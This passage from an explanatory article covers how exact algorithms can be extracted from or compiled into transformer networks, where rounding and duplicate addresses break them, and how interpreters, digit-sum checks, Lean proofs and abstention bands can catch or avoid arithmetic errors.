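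They also prove that no algorithm can take any two machines of this kind and calculate a safe test length, meaning one at which agreement on all shorter inputs guarantees agreement on every input. The proof starts from an arbitrary program N:

1. Build two machines that simulate N for as many steps as their input has symbols, taking identical actions as they do so.
2. Make their last actions differ only if N has stopped by then.
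3. The two machines now agree on every input exactly when N never stops.
4. A safe test length would therefore reveal, after finitely many tests, whether N ever stops. No algorithm can decide this for every program.

### Extracting a machine and proving it correct

This result does not rule out a proof for a particular machine. But the network's memory can take an enormous number of values, so Papazov and colleagues first extracted a smaller machine from the network in one of two ways.

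One method runs the network on many inputs and groups memories that lie close together. If two memories in a group lead to different actions, it halves the distance allowed within groups and starts again. For binary addition, this gave a machine with 22 states. The other method uses a version of the network whose weights are probabilities. Further training pushes these towards 0 and 1, and the most probable option in each case becomes the machine's rule. The resulting machine had 17 states. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) describes a related transformer design that converts into a readable program after training.

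The proof for the 22-state machine shows that it always does the same as the expert:

1. After the expert has processed k digits of the second number, its working row holds the first number plus the value of those k digits. It therefore ends with the correct sum.
2. The proof divides the expert's work into 27 phases, such as looking for the plus sign or passing on a carry, and matches each phase with states of the extracted machine.
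3. For every phase and every symbol that can occur in it, both machines write the same symbol, move the same way and enter matching phases. This takes 50 checks.
4. The machines start in matching states and every step keeps them matched, so they never diverge, however long the numbers are.

The proof for decimal multiplication needs 1,509 such checks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all eight proofs in the paper, and Papazov and colleagues verified them. Two of the proofs cover machines that can run any program for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, on binary input. The networks for these machines were trained on recordings of only five programs.

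### The machine is exact, but the network may not be

The proofs apply to the extracted machines. The network's own memory may drift away from a single 1 and many 0s, and its scores contain rounding errors. For the version with probabilities, let μ be the smallest lead of the right action over any other when the memory is exact. Let ε be the largest total drift in the memory and ρ the largest rounding error in a score. Drift can reduce the lead by at most ε, and rounding can change each of the two scores by ρ, so the network always takes the right action if

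μ > ε + 2ρ.

Nobody has proved that ε stays small enough in every run. In the sharpened arithmetic networks, each step can move up to about 0.00000012 of the memory's weight to wrong states. If none of that weight returned, the correct state could hold less than half the weight after about six million steps. A 5,000-digit sum can take 50 million steps. This worst case is probably too pessimistic, since some networks of this type completed 50 million steps correctly even before sharpening.

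A user can avoid the problem by using the network only to find a program, then running the extracted machine instead. For arithmetic this has little practical value, because someone had to write the expert program to make the recordings. The result matters more as evidence that ordinary training can find an exact rule from a few short examples.

### Exact lookup with calculated weights

One can also calculate a transformer's weights from a program instead of training them, much as a compiler turns source code into machine instructions. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues used weights set this way to emulate a simple computer in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. Such a network has to read exactly the right item from memory, which trained attention often fails to do.

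One solution stores the item at address j under the key (2j, −j²). To read address i, the network uses the query (i, 1), and the score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)².

This is highest when j = i. For i = 5, the scores are:

| Address j | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 |

The correct address always scores at least 1 higher than any other, however many addresses there are, so hard selection returns exactly the right item. Soft selection gives that item a weight of only about 0.56 at a temperature of 1, but 0.9999 at a temperature of 0.1. Adding more addresses hardly changes these weights because distant addresses score so low.

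But the scores grow with the square of the address, so they are subject to the same rounding limits as the two-unit step. The computer has to distinguish i² from i² − 1, which is guaranteed to work only up to address 4,096 in 32-bit arithmetic and address 16 in bfloat16.

### Percepta's interpreter and an independent rebuild

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, March 2026) describes a transformer from the company Percepta that runs C programs. A compiler translates the programs into WebAssembly, a simple instruction set, and the transformer's weights contain an interpreter for these instructions. The transformer cannot edit its earlier output, so it writes each change as new tokens and uses attention to find the latest values.

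Percepta's transformer has seven layers, and each attention head uses keys of two numbers, so the keys are points in a plane. Only points on the outer edge can have the highest score, so the system searches this edge instead of every key. This lets it produce more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. It solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

Tzamos states that if the compiled Sudoku program is correct, the transformer's execution of it is correct too. The post does not prove this or discuss how large an address can be before rounding breaks the lookup. It also does not explain how the network finds the latest value when a program writes to the same address twice. The two entries would have equal keys, and the post's rule for ties is to average the values.

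The post came without code or weights, so a software architect used Anthropic's Claude Code to rebuild the system from the description. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) reports that the rebuilt system had 12 instructions and 964 calculated weights. Its output matched an ordinary interpreter's token for token on every test program, including one for Fibonacci numbers.

The rebuild also included an attempt to train a transformer to do the same job. The transformer learned to fetch the two numbers in an addition perfectly but often failed to add them, and at best it got 39 of 50 test runs entirely right. This is good evidence that the design could represent the computation and that training was the obstacle. But the rebuild is much smaller than Percepta's system, and matching outputs on a few programs do not prove that either system is always right. Percepta published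 its own compiler later that month, which makes a more thorough check possible.

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why training can miss a solution that exists. If part of a program could be removed without changing any answer on the training examples, some of the compiled network's weights could also change without affecting those answers. The examples then do not determine these weights, even if they include the program's intermediate steps.

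### Where compiled weights still fail

Loom, a transformer whose calculated weights carry out 22 kinds of instruction, also uses the two-unit step for whole numbers, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t). Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, checked the model's subtraction on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. Loom represents each bit as −1 or 1, and after every instruction its last layer resets any stored value within 0.1 of either number to exactly that number, so small rounding errors cannot build up.

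Loom passed all 111 of its tests, but it is exact only for inputs that meet its conditions. For example, one instruction searches memory for a value and returns its address. This requires the value to be unique, which the compiler does not check. If the value occurs twice, attention averages the two addresses bit by bit. For addresses 4 and 10, the last four bits are (−1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and their average, (0, 0, 0, −1), is not an address.

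Rounding can also break a correct design. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added calculated arithmetic circuits to two existing language models and tested them on 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits:

| Version | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 12,800 examples | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| Calculated circuits, 16-bit | 99.17% | 100% |
| Calculated circuits, run separately in 32-bit | 100% | 100% |

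The first model's 16-bit version made ten mistakes. Sah calculates that a carry is safe if the error in an internal value stays below 0.5. For the largest values in the circuit, the worst-case error is below 0.15 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1.43 in bfloat16. The second model's 16-bit version is therefore not guaranteed to be exact on every input, although it had a perfect score.

Running a program inside a language model can also be very slow. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) cites a processor compiled into a Qwen model that takes about 53,000 tokens to produce one token from a tiny story-writing network. Chawla and Dhiman instead compiled a story-writing network directly into the model's layers, which takes one token per character. To keep the arithmetic exact, they had to restrict that network to small whole numbers, and it predicted text less well than the one running on the processor. The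 compiled version matches the restricted network exactly, but the network's predictions can still be wrong.

### Leaving exact work to ordinary programs

A language model can instead write a short program, have an ordinary interpreter run it, and read the result. The interpreter can also record its steps, which weakens Tzamos's objection that the model receives only an answer, whereas a compiled transformer writes out every step. The rebuild's report suggests that compiled weights have a clearer advantage when developers want to train a network through the calculation.

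For most exact work, the external program is the better choice. A model that gets one step in 1,000 wrong has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. If it can instead write a correct program for the whole calculation 99% of the time, only 1% of the results will be wrong. Those errors come from the instructions the model writes. An interpreter adds 555 and 446 correctly every time, but if the model copies 446 as 464, the interpreter returns 1,019 instead of 1,001.

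Software can also check an answer that a model has already given. A classic test for addition compares remainders after division by 9, which anyone can find by adding up digits. For 555 + 446:

- 555 has a digit sum of 15 and a remainder of 6.
- 446 has a digit sum of 14 and a remainder of 5.
- The answer must therefore have the same remainder as 6 + 5 = 11, which is 2.
- 1001 has a remainder of 2 and passes, while 0901 has a remainder of 1 and fails.

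A single missed carry changes the answer by a power of ten, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so this test catches every such mistake. It misses some other mistakes, such as 1010, and about one in nine random wrong answers would pass.

An incomplete check is least useful on the inputs where the model does worst. Suppose a system keeps asking until an answer passes, that each attempt is right with probability q, and that a wrong answer passes with probability a. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

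(1 − q)a/(q + (1 − q)a).

If a check accepts a wrong answer with probability a = 1/9, a model that is right 99% of the time has its share of wrong answers cut from 1% to 0.11% of those accepted. On an input where the model is right only 1% of the time, 92% of the accepted answers are still wrong. A complete check, with a = 0, never accepts a wrong answer, so a question the model gets wrong every time goes unanswered.

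### What a proof checker cannot catch

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, however unreliable the author is. In 2026, mathematicians could therefore rely on AI-written proofs that passed Lean, even though the models that wrote them make mistakes.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a bank wants to prove that no payment can overdraw an account, and someone writes this as b − p ≥ 0 for all natural numbers b (the balance) and p (the payment). In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the statement is true and has a very short proof. But it doesn't rule out a payment of 80 from a balance of 50.

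A person has to compare the formal statement with the real requirement, and testing the statement on a few known cases helps. This is usually much less work than checking the proof. But translating a requirement into a formal statement can introduce errors. The translation system that György and colleagues cite got fewer than half of the unfamiliar statements right.

A check may also cover only part of an argument. In the proofs by Papazov and colleagues, software confirms that the two machines match in every listed phase, but people checked the argument that these phases cover every possible calculation. If the list had left out a phase, the software could still have passed every item on it.

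### Declining to answer near a boundary

Many tasks have neither an exact program nor a formal statement to check. For these tasks, a system can decline to answer when its margin is small and pass the question to a person or a slower method.

Suppose a network adds 555 and 446 by estimating the carry into the thousands column. The lower digits give 0.555 + 0.446 = 1.001, and the carry is the whole part, 1. Suppose also that the estimate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the figure that Wen and colleagues found for Qwen3-4B on longer sums. The system declines whenever its estimate is within 0.1 of a whole number:

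| Rule | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| Decline within 0.1 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |

On this sum, the rule prevents nearly all wrong answers, but when the system does answer, it is still almost as likely to be wrong as right. If the true values are spread evenly between whole numbers, the overall error rate falls from 4% to less than 0.1%, while the system declines to answer 20% of the time. These refusals add up in longer calculations. If a sum needs ten such carries and they are independent, the system completes it only about 11% of the time.

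The rule fails when the network is confidently wrong, because the margin measures the distance to the network's own boundary, which may be far from the correct one. For example, an adder that processes each column separately can give the hundreds column of 555 + 446 a carry of exactly 0. This is as far as possible from the threshold at 1/2, so the system returns the wrong answer.

If a boundary is only slightly misplaced, a wide enough band around it can still cover the errors. For example, if a thermostat switches at 18.2 degrees instead of 18, declining to answer within 0.1 degrees of 18.2 still leaves wrong answers between 18 and 18.1. Widening the band to 0.2 degrees on each side removes them all. Choosing the right width requires knowing how far the boundary has moved.

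Developers can choose the band from the margins of known wrong answers. Random tests may not find any, so developers need structured tests or failures collected in use. Even then, the band may not cover a kind of failure that nobody has seen.
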